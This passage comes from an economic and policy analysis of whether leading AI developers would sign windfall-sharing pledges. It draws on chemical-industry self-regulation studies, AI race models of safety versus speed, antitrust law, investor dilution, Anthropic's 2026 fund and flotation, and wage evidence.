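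The vaccine race disproves the strongest version of the critics' claim, that a company with a real chance of winning will never promise to give up the gains. It also suggests that someone who controls something a company badly needs can get such a promise by demanding it as a condition. But five companies are too few to establish a general rule, and the circumstances were unusual. People were dying every day, governments were the main customers, and a company that seemed greedy risked immediate anger.

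### The most criticised chemical companies joined Responsible Care

Members of Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's code of conduct, promise to pollute less and run their plants more safely. Unlike a pledge to share gains, this has costs that begin immediately rather than after a win. But researchers have good data on which companies joined, which stayed out, and how both groups behaved afterwards.

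The industry's trade association created the code in 1989, five years after a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans who viewed the industry favourably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The association made adopting the code a condition of membership. The code included more than 100 management practices but did not require companies to cut pollution. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress.

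The leading study of who joined is King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. Of these firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. To measure pollution, they added up each facility's reported releases of 246 chemicals, giving the most toxic up to 5,000 times as much weight as the mildest, and compared the total with that expected from a facility of the same size in the same line of business. They measured how well known each firm was by asking business students whether they recognised its name or brands.

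The firms that joined tended to be larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals. They also tended to pollute more than similar firms and to work in dirtier parts of the industry, a pattern known as adverse selection. They weren't weak businesses, but they were the most exposed to criticism, and membership gave them some protection. After an accident, for example, a company could point to the code as evidence that it had not been negligent.

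King and Lenox add that members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their pollution more carefully. But their finding about size and fame doesn't depend on those reports, and other programmes have shown the same pattern. In the 1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency's voluntary 33/50 programme asked companies to cut their releases of certain toxic chemicals by a third and then by half. Innes and Sam (2008) cite three studies that found larger firms more likely to take part, and name green marketing and potential legal liability among the motives.

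If AI developers behave like chemical companies, the ones the public blames most will be the readiest to sign, and those are more likely to be leaders than developers that are behind. But the comparison does little to reassure critics about the quality of the pledges. A chemical company could deflect criticism by joining Responsible Care without doing much, while a leading AI developer that signed a Windfall Clause could one day owe hundreds of billions of dollars. The need to deflect criticism therefore better explains why leaders would make small or vague pledges than why they would make large, binding ones.

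In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash reach a similar conclusion about the Environmental Protection Agency's voluntary programmes. They predict low participation in all but the most inconsequential programmes, because the agency can offer businesses only modest rewards.

### Joining changed little until someone could expel members

King and Lenox found no evidence that members of Responsible Care reduced their pollution faster than other firms. In a simple comparison, members improved more slowly. When they controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but that test relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period.

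Firms choose whether to join the programme, which can bias comparisons between members and non-members. If the firms that find it hardest to cut pollution are the ones that join, the programme will look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to avoid this bias in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. In their example, local political pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might lead the whole company to join, but would not directly change how much a Dow plant in Louisiana pollutes.

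They applied this method to data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and again found no reduction in pollution from Responsible Care membership. In some versions of the analysis, members' plants released 7% to 9% more toxicity-weighted air pollution than comparable plants, offsetting about a year of the industry's normal progress. Bowen (2017), in *Marking Their Own Homework*, notes that industry self-regulation schemes often fall short.

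The chemical industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period King and Lenox studied. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn attention to the firms that stayed out. A list of AI signatories could similarly make a leading developer's refusal more conspicuous, even if the signatures change little.

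Other trade associations were stricter. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four programmes in a 2003 study of more than 4,000 firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. Dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one programme, and cleaner firms were more likely to join another. Lenox writes in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (2003) that the programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members who broke the rules, while the others did not. With only four programmes, he and Nash could not rule out other differences, and he presents expulsion as only a likely explanation.

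According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, the chemical distributors' association suspended several companies that missed its first deadline in 1992, expelled three that refused to send their policies to an outside checker, and later expelled nine more that refused an inspection. Responsible Care had expelled no companies, although some reportedly resigned under pressure.

The distributors accepted these rules because the large chemical manufacturers that supplied them were already inspecting them, and one strict code was easier to follow than a separate inspection for every supplier. As with Oxford and AstraZeneca, the pressure came from a business partner the company could not easily do without. AI developers depend in a similar way on chip makers, cloud providers and large customers, any of which could in principle require a pledge. However, some of those partners own shares in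 the developers, so a pledge would give away part of their own future profits.

Responsible Care later became stricter too. By 2002, the industry had replaced its old codes and introduced a compulsory security programme with outside checks, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits his work with Lenox for directly helping to improve Responsible Care.

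Expulsion would not work as well for a Windfall Clause. A chemical distributor that loses its membership may lose business, so it has a reason to follow the rules. An AI developer that has just earned a windfall might welcome expulsion if it also cancelled the debt. The organisers could still use expulsion against a company that hid its accounts or missed the small early payments, but they would have to write the contract so that an expelled company still owed the money.

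## Can a firm in the lead gain by signing?

The expected-cost formula leaves out any effect a pledge has on how firms compete. In a model by Bova and colleagues that includes this effect, a pledge gives firms less reason to cut corners on safety, so the winner is less likely to cause a disaster. A leader can gain from signing even if it gives away most of its winnings, because a disaster would have left it with nothing. The argument holds for a leader with a rival close behind, but not for one that is far ahead.

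### A race in which safety costs speed

The model extends the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each firm has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI works without causing a disaster. Precautions slow a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the firm with the highest score wins.

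A firm gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster, and every firm gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the firm gets 1 minus its "enmity". A firm with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a firm with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 in capability and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose full safety, the laggard could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below 0.8. Its payoff would then be nearly 0.8, compared with 0.5 if it let the leader win. The leader therefore has to cut its safety too, and the laggard can respond by cutting further.

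This stops when the leader's safety reaches 0.4. To overtake it then, the laggard would have to go below 0.2, and its payoff would be no better than the 0.2 it gets by losing. The general rule, up to a maximum of 1, is:

Leader's safety = capability gap ÷ enmity

The leader wins this race, but with a 60% chance of disaster. Its payoff is 0.4 and the laggard's is 0.2.

The leader takes these risks because of the firm trailing it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support for the idea that trailing makes people reckless. Participants who were behind in a simulated race were more inclined to choose unsafe development.

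### How giving money away can make the leader safer

Bova and colleagues add two quantities. One is the share of the prize that the winner has pledged. The other is "donation enmity", which measures how bad it is, from a firm's point of view, for the money to go to good causes, again compared with a disaster. At 0.3, a firm gets 70% as much value from a donated prize as from one it wins and keeps. The payoffs become:

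Winner's payoff = winner's safety × (1 − pledged share × donation enmity)

Loser's payoff = winner's safety × [(1 − pledged share) × (1 − enmity) + pledged share × (1 − donation enmity)]

With a donation enmity of 0.3 and a pledge of 68%, winning safely is worth 0.80 instead of 1. Losing to a safe winner is worth 0.64 instead of 0.50, because the laggard would rather see the money go to good causes than to its rival. The laggard therefore has much less to gain by overtaking.

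The leader can now choose full safety. The laggard would have to cut its own safety to 0.8 to beat the leader, for a payoff of 0.8 × 0.80, or 0.64. It gets the same payoff by losing, so it has no reason to try. The leader's payoff doubles from 0.40 to 0.80, and the laggard's more than triples from 0.20 to 0.64.

A pledge of 68% is best for the leader here because it is the smallest that brings full safety. A smaller pledge would leave some risk of disaster, and a larger one would give away more money without making anyone safer. Even a pledge of 100% would give the leader 0.70, well above the 0.40 it gets with no pledge.

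### A secure leader loses by signing

If the gap is 0.5 or more, the leader can choose full safety without any pledge, because the laggard would have to take too much risk to catch up. The same 68% pledge then cuts the leader's payoff from 1 to 0.80 and raises the laggard's from 0.50 to 0.64. The leader loses more than the laggard gains, so the laggard couldn't fully compensate the leader for signing and still come out ahead.

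The table applies the formulas to other gaps, with enmity still at 0.5 and donation enmity at 0.3.

| Capability gap | Leader, no pledge | Leader, 68% pledge | Laggard, no pledge | Laggard, 68% pledge | Pledge that suits the leader best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 85% |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 68% |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 49% |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 26% |
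| 0.5 or more | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.64 | None |

The laggard gains from the 68% pledge whatever the size of the gap, but the leader gains only if its lead is below about 0.4. As the lead grows, the leader wants a smaller pledge, and eventually none. The critics claim that laggards will sign and leaders won't, and this holds even in their opponents' model if the leader is far enough ahead.

A leader with rivals close behind is in a different position, and today's AI industry may be closer to that case, since the most capable developer changes several times a year. But nobody can measure the gap between two AI developers on the model's scale, where a lead of 0.5 means a firm could accept the slowdown from half of all possible precautions and still be level with its rival. The model shows that a leader can gain by signing, but not whether any particular leader would.

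### Signing before anyone knows who is ahead

Firms might also sign before they know who will lead. In Bova and colleagues' base case, two firms have an enmity of 0.5, and each firm's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. Without a pledge, the race ends in disaster about 23% of the time, and a firm that doesn't yet know its position has an expected payoff of 0.58.

If both firms pledge everything, the winner has no reason to cut corners, and each firm gets 1 minus its donation enmity whoever wins. Signing is therefore worthwhile if donation enmity is below 0.42. Bova and colleagues call this threshold the donation enmity limit. A higher limit means firms will accept a pledge they like less.

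The limit rises as the race becomes more dangerous. The formulas give a limit of 0.54 with three firms instead of two, and 0.67 with five. Both figures are above the enmity of 0.5, so firms would agree to give the whole prize away even if they disliked the donations more than a rival's victory. At that point the race is so dangerous that almost any way of avoiding it is attractive.

These averages combine results for the eventual leader and the eventual laggard. At a donation enmity of 0.3, a full pledge gives both firms 0.70. Without it, the leader would have averaged 0.77 and the laggard 0.39. Firms sign early because they might end up behind, but the one that ends up ahead would, on average, have done better without the pledge.

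Bova and colleagues nevertheless conclude that firms would rarely want to leave an early agreement after learning their positions. They base this on a separate limit for pledges that firms make once everyone's capability is known:

Late limit = 1 ÷ (1 + leader's safety without a pledge)

For the leader with a gap of 0.2, whose safety would be 0.4, the late limit is 0.71. The late limit never falls below 0.5, and in the base case it averages about 0.59, compared with 0.42 for early pledges. Bova and colleagues infer that agreement usually gets easier as information arrives, so firms that signed early will want to stay.

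But the late limit shows only whether some pledge would benefit the leader, and the leader may already have made a much larger one. At a donation enmity of 0.3, a leader that has pledged everything gets 0.70, so it would prefer no agreement if its own safety would otherwise exceed 0.70. This happens when the gap is above 0.35, as it is in 68% of base-case races. In 56% of races the gap is at least 0.5, and the leader would be better off without any pledge. The average late limit still counts each of these secure leaders as 0.5, although the only pledge they would accept is zero.

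Bova and colleagues say that a winner would want to weaken a strong early pledge, but think it would still prefer that pledge to none. This is wrong more often than not in their own base case, where most leaders would want to get out and laggards would want to stay in.

### Why firms have to value the money they give away

The results depend heavily on donation enmity. Suppose a firm cares only about profit and would get nothing if it lost. A rival's win and a donated prize are then both as bad for it as a disaster, so its enmity and donation enmity are both 1. If both firms are like this, a pledge makes winning worth less, but losing is worth nothing either way, so the laggard will still take almost any risk to overtake. With a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety is only 0.2 with or without the pledge, and the pledge's only effect is to cost the winner money.

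Generosity can lower a firm's donation enmity. A donation enmity of 0.3 corresponds to valuing a donated dollar at about 70 cents, more than the 50 cents assumed earlier for a firm that is willing to share. But a selfish firm can also have a lower donation enmity if it has an ordinary business that a disaster would destroy. Suppose that business would make up 70% of the firm's value after a win. If the firm gave away the entire windfall, it would keep 70% of that value, but after a disaster it would have nothing. Google fits this description better than a laboratory that sells only AI.

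A different race model produces a similar result for selfish firms. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three evenly matched labs during the period when AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each lab keeps a business worth 1 if there is no catastrophe, and one of them also wins a prize worth 3. In an illustrative scenario, the labs race through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe.

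Gan attributes most of this speed to competition for the prize. He doesn't consider benefit-sharing pledges, but in his equations, if all three labs pledged two thirds of the prize, the effect would be the same as making the contest half as decisive. The period would then last 29 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 49%. Ignoring a small discount for the delay, each lab's expected payoff would rise from 0.50 to 0.68, even if it placed no value on the donated money.

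This result reverses if the race is less dangerous. In Gan's example with a 25% chance of catastrophe, each lab expects 1.5 without a pledge and at most 1.33 with one, even if the danger disappeared completely. Whether a lab gains from the pledge therefore depends on how likely catastrophe is, and developers disagree widely about that.

Fear of disaster might also fail to slow the race. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe harms every player no matter who causes it, so the risk, however large, cancels out of the decision to move first. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a firm faces more risk if it wins recklessly than if it lets a careful rival win.

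Bova and colleagues also assume that nobody can earn a windfall without risking disaster. A pledge then costs money only if someone wins, and it improves safety only in that case too, so the chance of a windfall doesn't affect their results. If some windfalls come from harmless products, the pledge costs just as much on those but prevents no disasters. In the case with a gap of 0.2, the leader would still gain overall unless about two thirds of possible windfalls came from harmless products. With a wider gap, a smaller share would be enough to erase the leader's gain.

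### If the winner chooses where the money goes

Bova and colleagues assume that every firm has the same donation enmity, meaning that all firms feel equally good or bad about where the money goes. That is unlikely if the winner chooses the recipients. *A Windfall Clause for CEO Could Worsen AI Race Dynamics*, an article on the EA Forum, argues that a pledge would then give the chief executive control of money that would otherwise go to ordinary shareholders, and that the executive could spend it on political causes. Rival executives would have more reason to fear losing.

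The model can show how this would happen. Suppose both firms pledge everything, with the gap still at 0.2 and enmity still at 0.5. Suppose also that each firm's donation enmity is 0.1 for causes it would choose itself and 0.6 for causes its rival would choose. The pledges then lower the value of winning safely from 1 to 0.9 and the value of losing to a safe winner from 0.5 to 0.4, which makes losing worse relative to winning. The leader's safety falls from 0.40 to 0.36, and its payoff falls to 0.32.

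The article suggests that firms agree on the same beneficiaries in advance. O'Keefe and colleagues planned something close to this, since their clause would send the money to an outside body. Anthropic's fund currently has the weakness the article describes, because the company's own board decides how to spend the money. A rival has little reason to race less hard if the winner will keep control of its own donations.

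### Every rival has to join

Bova and colleagues also assume that all competitors sign. To achieve this, they propose an assurance condition, under which a pledge takes effect only if every rival makes it too. A firm can then sign without worrying that it alone will give away its prize.

The condition matters because signing alone achieves much less. In the case with a gap of 0.2, suppose only the leader pledges 68%. The laggard is still fairly tempted to overtake because it would keep the whole prize if it won. By the same reasoning as before, the leader's safety rises only to 0.55, and its payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.44, compared with 0.80 when both firms sign. Gan similarly finds that one lab's decision to slow down reduces risk much less than a rule that binds every lab.

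An assurance condition also gives each firm a veto. A secure leader that expects to lose from the agreement can stop it by declining to sign, and so can a developer in a country whose government wants it to race. The benefit of an agreement in the model grows with the number of competitors, but so does the difficulty of getting everyone to join.

The condition also makes signing even cheaper for a laggard. If the laggard is confident that the leader will refuse, it can promise its entire windfall, expect to pay nothing and still enjoy the publicity. Outsiders should therefore give little credit to a conditional pledge until every rival has accepted it. Organisers could reduce the problem by making the pledge binding once every firm with a serious chance of winning has signed, but they would have to decide which firms those are.

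Six large AI and chip companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but, according to Gan, has no penalties and places no limit on how fast they develop AI. It shows that a government can persuade the leading American developers to sign a joint agreement, but committing to it required far less than pledging a large share of their profits would.

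Finally, the firms have to believe that the winner will pay. If the laggard expects the leader to find a way out, it has as much reason to overtake as before, and the leader has to cut its safety just as far. The pledge must therefore be credible during the race, years before any money is due. (Whether a court could enforce it against a winner is a separate problem.)

### When firms know their own strength

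These results apply to firms that, when they sign, know either every firm's capabilities or no firm's, not even their own. Bova and colleagues left out the case that concerns critics most, in which each firm knows only its own capabilities.

Armstrong and colleagues studied a race with private information, though without pledges. A firm that knows only its own capability takes more precautions the stronger it is, because it is more confident of winning. In the base case with two firms, a firm chooses full safety if its capability is at least 1.5 out of 2. The race ends in disaster about 19% of the time, compared with 23% when capabilities are public. If firms don't even know their own capabilities, they choose full safety and there is no disaster.

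It is possible to add a pledge to this version of the race and see which firms would want it. Suppose both firms would pledge everything, and donation enmity is 0.3, so that each would get 0.70. For a firm with capability c, up to 1.5, the expected payoff without a pledge is:

Payoff without a pledge = 0.3125 + c² ÷ 4

A very weak firm expects only about 0.31, so it is eager to sign. A firm with a capability of 1.5 expects 0.88, so it would refuse. The weakest 62% of firms, those with a capability below about 1.24, would want the agreement and the strongest 38% would not, which is the adverse selection that critics predict. In 61% of races, the eventual winner would have preferred not to sign.

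This calculation leaves out what each firm would learn from the other's answer. Some firms might choose whether to sign based on how well their answer hides their strength. That could make the list of signatories harder to interpret, but strong firms would still have no obvious new reason to want the agreement itself.

Secrecy also makes restraint harder to maintain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can speed up or pause at any time. If the risk of disaster is high enough, the firms may hold back out of self-interest, without any pledge. But a firm that can hide new capabilities until it releases them is more tempted to break away, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Developers keep some models unreleased, and a rival may not know how far ahead the leader is until it is too late to bargain.

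### Could rivals insure one another?

Firms that don't yet know who will win face a gamble, since one may earn trillions while the others lose their market. They could reduce the risk by promising that the winner will pay the others. Suppose two firms are equally likely to win a $1 trillion windfall, and compare a promise to give half to charity with a promise to give half to the rival.

| Promise made by both firms | A firm's share if it wins | Its share if the rival wins | Average |
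|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 trillion | Nothing | $500 billion |
| Half to charity | $500 billion | Nothing | $250 billion |
| Half to the rival | $500 billion | $500 billion | $500 billion |

If the firms promise to pay each other, each is certain to receive $500 billion and gives up nothing on average, so a cautious board might agree even with no interest in charity. If they promise to pay charity instead, the loser still gets nothing, so neither firm is insured against losing. The model by Bova and colleagues includes a form of insurance only because the loser takes some satisfaction in the donations, but that satisfaction gives a company no money for its staff or shareholders.

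Like an early pledge, the hedge becomes much less attractive to a firm that pulls ahead. If one firm has a 30% chance of winning and the other has a 1% chance, swapping half of their windfalls would cut the leader's expected windfall from $300 billion to $155 billion and raise the laggard's from $10 billion to $155 billion. The leader would agree only to a very uneven swap, such as 1.7% of its own windfall for half of the laggard's. Even then, the leader would have only a 1% chance of receiving anything, because the laggard would pay only if it won.

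Many shareholders already have this insurance. An index fund that owns shares in every large technology company profits whichever one wins, and large companies also buy stakes in their rivals. Tech Policy Press' *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies* describes big technology firms' partnerships with AI start-ups as "an insurance in case their own efforts fail". Google, for example, owns 13.4% of Anthropic. If Anthropic pledged half of a windfall to charity, Google's stake would pay out less just when Google needed it.

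Shareholders who own several competitors don't need the firms to pay one another, and a gift to charity costs them money whichever firm wins. But a disaster would also hurt them whichever firm caused it, so they might support a pledge if they thought it would make the race safer.

A formal agreement between rivals is likely to run into antitrust law, which forbids agreements that weaken competition. If two firms split the windfall equally whoever wins, each has less reason to build the better product. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, identify a tension between competition law and cooperation among AI developers, including schemes to redistribute windfall profits. Passively owning shares in rivals is legally safer. Lambert, in *Mere Common Ownership and the Antitrust Laws*, distinguishes investors who only own shares in several competitors from those who also arrange an illicit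 agreement, and argues that condemning ownership alone would probably do more harm than good.

Pledges to charity carry less antitrust risk, but they don't avoid it entirely. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a legal analysis of the clause under English law, notes that a "concerted practice" between competitors needn't involve a signed contract. Even a public announcement can count if it makes rivals more certain about what a company will do. An unlawful arrangement is automatically void, and the companies can face fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. The analysis concludes that a violation is unlikely, partly because each developer would have a separate agreement with the body receiving the money and its own good reasons to sign.

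An assurance condition would weaken that defence, because each firm's promise would explicitly depend on its competitors making the same promise. The analysis advises signatories not to urge their rivals to join, which would make it hard to get every rival to sign. It suggests asking the British competition authority for an opinion in advance. The authority can exempt an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress and meets certain other conditions, but it has traditionally interpreted progress narrowly, treating even improvements in public health as irrelevant.

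In these models, safety improves because firms compete less fiercely for the prize, which would also worry a competition authority. A government that wanted the safety benefit could require every developer to share its windfall, so that firms wouldn't have to agree among themselves. A leader would then have to pay whether or not it gained from sharing, and the public's share wouldn't depend on the leader's decision to sign.

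## Do investors and employees make a pledge cheaper or dearer?

A developer needs money and skilled staff long before it can earn a windfall, and a pledge can change what both cost. Signing has an immediate cost if investors pay less for the firm's shares, and an immediate benefit if researchers accept lower pay to work there. The signing rule has to include both effects, and either could differ between leaders and laggards.

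### Why investors might prefer firms that haven't signed

The Windfall Clause works like an extra tax on very large profits, so an investor choosing between two equally promising developers would earn more from the one that hadn't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues take this worry seriously because public-spirited firms are probably the most likely to sign. If investors moved their capital to rivals, the clause would make a public-spirited firm less likely to win.

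One solution proposed in 2020 was to let signatories give the public shares instead of cash. A signatory could then sell new investors preferred shares, which would have a better claim on windfall profits than the public's shares.

A former equity analyst objected that the form of payment makes little difference. A company that owes $1 billion in cash can raise it by selling $1 billion of new shares, and a company that owes $1 billion in shares can spend $1 billion buying other shares back. The owners lose the same amount either way. Giving new investors priority doesn't help much either, because priority matters mainly in bankruptcy, and a bankrupt company would owe nothing under the clause.

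Exempting new shares from the clause would protect new investors, but it would also let the firm escape its pledge. Suppose a company with 80 shares signs the pledge and then sells 10 exempt shares. The top rate of 50% now applies to only 80 of its 90 shares, so the company can never owe more than 44.4% of its profit. A start-up that raised money many times and paid its staff in exempt shares could reduce the covered shares to about 1% of the total. It could then buy those shares back and owe nothing.

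The clause's designers later leaned towards creating a special class of shares at signing and holding them in trust. These shares would rank behind all others, so they would be worth very little unless the company became enormously valuable.

### Who pays when investors know about the pledge

Suppose founders own all 100 million shares of a company worth $1 billion, and they need $250 million from new investors. With no pledge, they sell 25 million new shares at $10 each. The company is then worth $1.25 billion, including the new cash, and the investors own a fifth of it.

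Now suppose everyone knows before the sale that the public will end up with a tenth of the company. Investors still want $250 million of value for their $250 million, so they offer only $8.75 a share and receive about 28.6 million shares. The public's tenth is worth $125 million, and the founders bear the whole cost.

| | No pledge | Pledge known before the sale | Surprise pledge after the sale |
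|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a new share | $10.00 | $8.75 | $10.00 |
| Value of founders' stake | $1,000 million | $875 million | $900 million |
| Value of new investors' stake | $250 million | $250 million | $225 million |
| Value of public's stake | None | $125 million | $125 million |

Investors can respond to a firm's pledge by paying less for its shares instead of avoiding the firm. They lose money only if they didn't expect the pledge when they bought. The cost of a pledge made on a company's first day therefore falls mostly on the founder, while a later pledge also costs people who paid full price for their shares.

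Anthropic made its pledge late, after investors had already bought in. They put $65 billion into the company in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, according to SmartAsset's *Anthropic IPO*, for a stake of about 6.7%. Unless they expected the pledged fund, they bore roughly $4.7 billion of its $70 billion cost. They had little reason to complain, since the company's value had risen by nearly half between their investment and the pledge.

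A pledge can still discourage investment in new projects. Suppose the $1 billion company could spend $250 million on a data centre that would add $270 million to its value. If it has promised the public 10% of everything it would otherwise pay its owners, the owners keep $900 million without the data centre. With it, their share is $1,143 million, but subtracting the $250 million they spent leaves $893 million, so they don't build it.

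The result changes if the public already holds a tenth of the shares. The company can pay for the data centre by selling new shares, which dilute the public's stake along with everyone else's. Building then raises the value of the founders' stake from $900 million to $918 million, so it makes sense to build.

The analyst was right that paying in shares can't spare existing owners the cost, but issuing a block of shares at the start avoids penalising later investment. An independent body that holds real shares can also refuse to sell them back, so the company can't escape the pledge by buying them. Anthropic's fund doesn't have that protection yet, because the company owns it. At the same rate, the Windfall Clause would discourage investment less than this example does, because it applies to profit after costs, but its upper rates are 20% and 50%.

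The loss matters most to young laboratories, which must keep selling shares to raise money. In the 2060 example, the clause reduced the value of any firm with no other business by 9.8%, whatever its odds of winning. Such a firm would have to sell about 11% more shares to raise the same amount, so signing is not quite free for a laggard, even though it expects never to pay.

### What Anthropic's flotation showed

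Investors had a month to consider Anthropic's pledge before they bought shares. However, three days after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted that the company hadn't disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive the money. According to SmartAsset, the 5% is a share of "fully diluted" equity, which includes shares the company may have to issue later.

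On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic also reminded investors of its duty to the public, but they had larger risks to consider than a 5% fund. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risk warnings in the roughly 300-page filing. The risks included catastrophic accidents, a legal fight with the Pentagon and possible nationalisation.

Demand was strong anyway. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83, above its expected range of $70 to $78, and Zinner reports that the shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately to seven technology companies. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the two sales after fees.

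The private sale is weak evidence of what ordinary investors think. Five of the seven buyers already sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners, so they profit from its spending as well as its shares. Google's $10 billion and AMD's $2.5 billion also replaced financing the two companies had already promised.

The flotation shows that a leading developer can pledge 5% of its shares and still raise a record sum. The pledge's cost is unknown because nobody knows what the share price would have been without it. If buyers valued the whole company the same with or without the pledge, and treated the fund's shares as permanently given away, each share would have been worth about $87.40 without the fund. Anthropic could have raised the same money by selling about 931 million shares instead of 980 million. But a difference of $4.40 is hard to detect in an offering whose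 final price was $9 above the middle of its expected range.

Simple comparisons with the offer price lead to opposite conclusions. The price was above the range, which suggests that investors didn't mind the pledge, but it was well below what some traders had expected before the pledge. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reported in early September that traders on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance of a first-day value of at least $2 trillion at about 60%. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

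A lot of other news came out between those dates. Mowshowitz writes that prediction markets marked Anthropic down by about 4% when its third-quarter revenue became known, nearly as much as the fund's whole expected effect. Rijo (2026) then reported, in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, that the company had gone from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss in the third.

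The usual way to isolate the effect of one piece of news is to compare share prices just before and after it. Anthropic's shares didn't trade publicly in October, but Amazon's did. Amazon owned about 14.6% of Anthropic and would have borne roughly $10 billion of the fund's cost. That is less than 1% of Amazon's value, too little to distinguish from an ordinary day's price movement.

Some investors may even have thought the fund was worth its cost. Giving away 5% of a company pays for itself if it makes a government ten percentage points less likely to take half the company. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that seizing a firm that had promised to share its profits worldwide would also anger other countries. Anthropic hasn't promised to spend the money worldwide, which weakens this argument.

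### How investors have treated other sharing terms

OpenAI raised billions of dollars, mostly from Microsoft, while it capped investors' profits, although later investors pressed it to remove the cap. A cap of a hundred times the original stake costs investors little if they never expect to reach it. OpenAI's fundraising is therefore better evidence that investors will accept sharing terms they don't expect to take effect than that they will accept terms they expect to cost them money.

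Google's 2004 flotation shows why one offer price proves little about how investors value a pledge. Google had already made its 1% charitable pledge when it sold its shares at $85, far below its original range of $108 to $135. Few people would attribute the low price to the pledge, because Google set the price through an unfamiliar auction and many investors thought the original range was too high.

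Analysts have focused more on Anthropic's legal form than on its sharing terms. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that the company's status as a public benefit corporation could make some investors discount the stock. Ortutay reports that shareholders generally don't favour the form, because it gives the board more power. The few public benefit corporations already listed, such as Warby Parker and Lemonade, are much smaller than Anthropic, so they offer little guidance.

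PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 before the prospectus came out and allowed for a score between 5.5 and 8.5 afterwards, the widest range on its scorecard. PitchBook was unsure who would control the company. A public benefit corporation can keep every dollar it earns for its shareholders, so a discount that investors applied for the legal form wouldn't measure the cost of a pledge.

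Investors probably charge a developer roughly what they expect to lose from its sharing terms, as in the dilution example. That could be a lot of money for a leading developer, but there is little sign that investors refuse to invest over such terms.

### The claim of 38% lower wages

Employees could offset some of the cost of a pledge by accepting less pay from a responsible employer. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one.

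If a pledge really cut pay by 38%, the saving would cover much of the pledge's cost, even for a leading developer. Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for computing and infrastructure, according to SmartAsset. If the other $5.3 billion had all been pay, a 38% saving would come to $2 billion a year. Under the 0.9 method, that saving would be worth about $20 billion if it continued forever, or roughly $14 billion in the 2010 dollars used in the 2060 example. By comparison, the pledge has an expected cost of $19.5 billion for a firm with a 30% chance of winning and payments 41 years away.

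But the 38% figure compares firms at opposite ends of a scale. Some of the gap may come from disreputable firms having to pay extra, which is weak evidence of what an ordinary firm would save by improving its reputation. The firms may also differ in location, industry or the kind of people they hire.

Karine Nyborg and Tao Zhang tried to allow for such differences in *Is Corporate Social Responsibility Associated with Lower Wages?* (2013) by combining Norwegian pay records with an employer-branding company's data on firms' reputations. Firms with better reputations paid less, even after they adjusted for many other characteristics. This makes the basic idea more believable, but an association can't show that staff would accept lower pay if their employer made a pledge.

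### Experiments with real jobs

In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (2016), Vanessa Burbano tested whether hearing about an employer's social responsibility causes workers to accept less pay. She hired people for short jobs on two online marketplaces, Elance and Amazon Mechanical Turk, and told a randomly chosen group about the employer's social responsibility. On both sites, those workers were willing to accept less. The best performers responded most strongly, giving up the extra pay they would otherwise have wanted for better work.

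Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List set up their own company for *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019). They hired real workers and varied both the pay and whether the job advertisement mentioned a social purpose. Mentioning one increased the number of applicants by 25%, about as much as a 36% pay rise would have, and attracted more productive people. The 36% figure covers only the effect on applications, so it doesn't show how much less a company with a social purpose could pay its workers.

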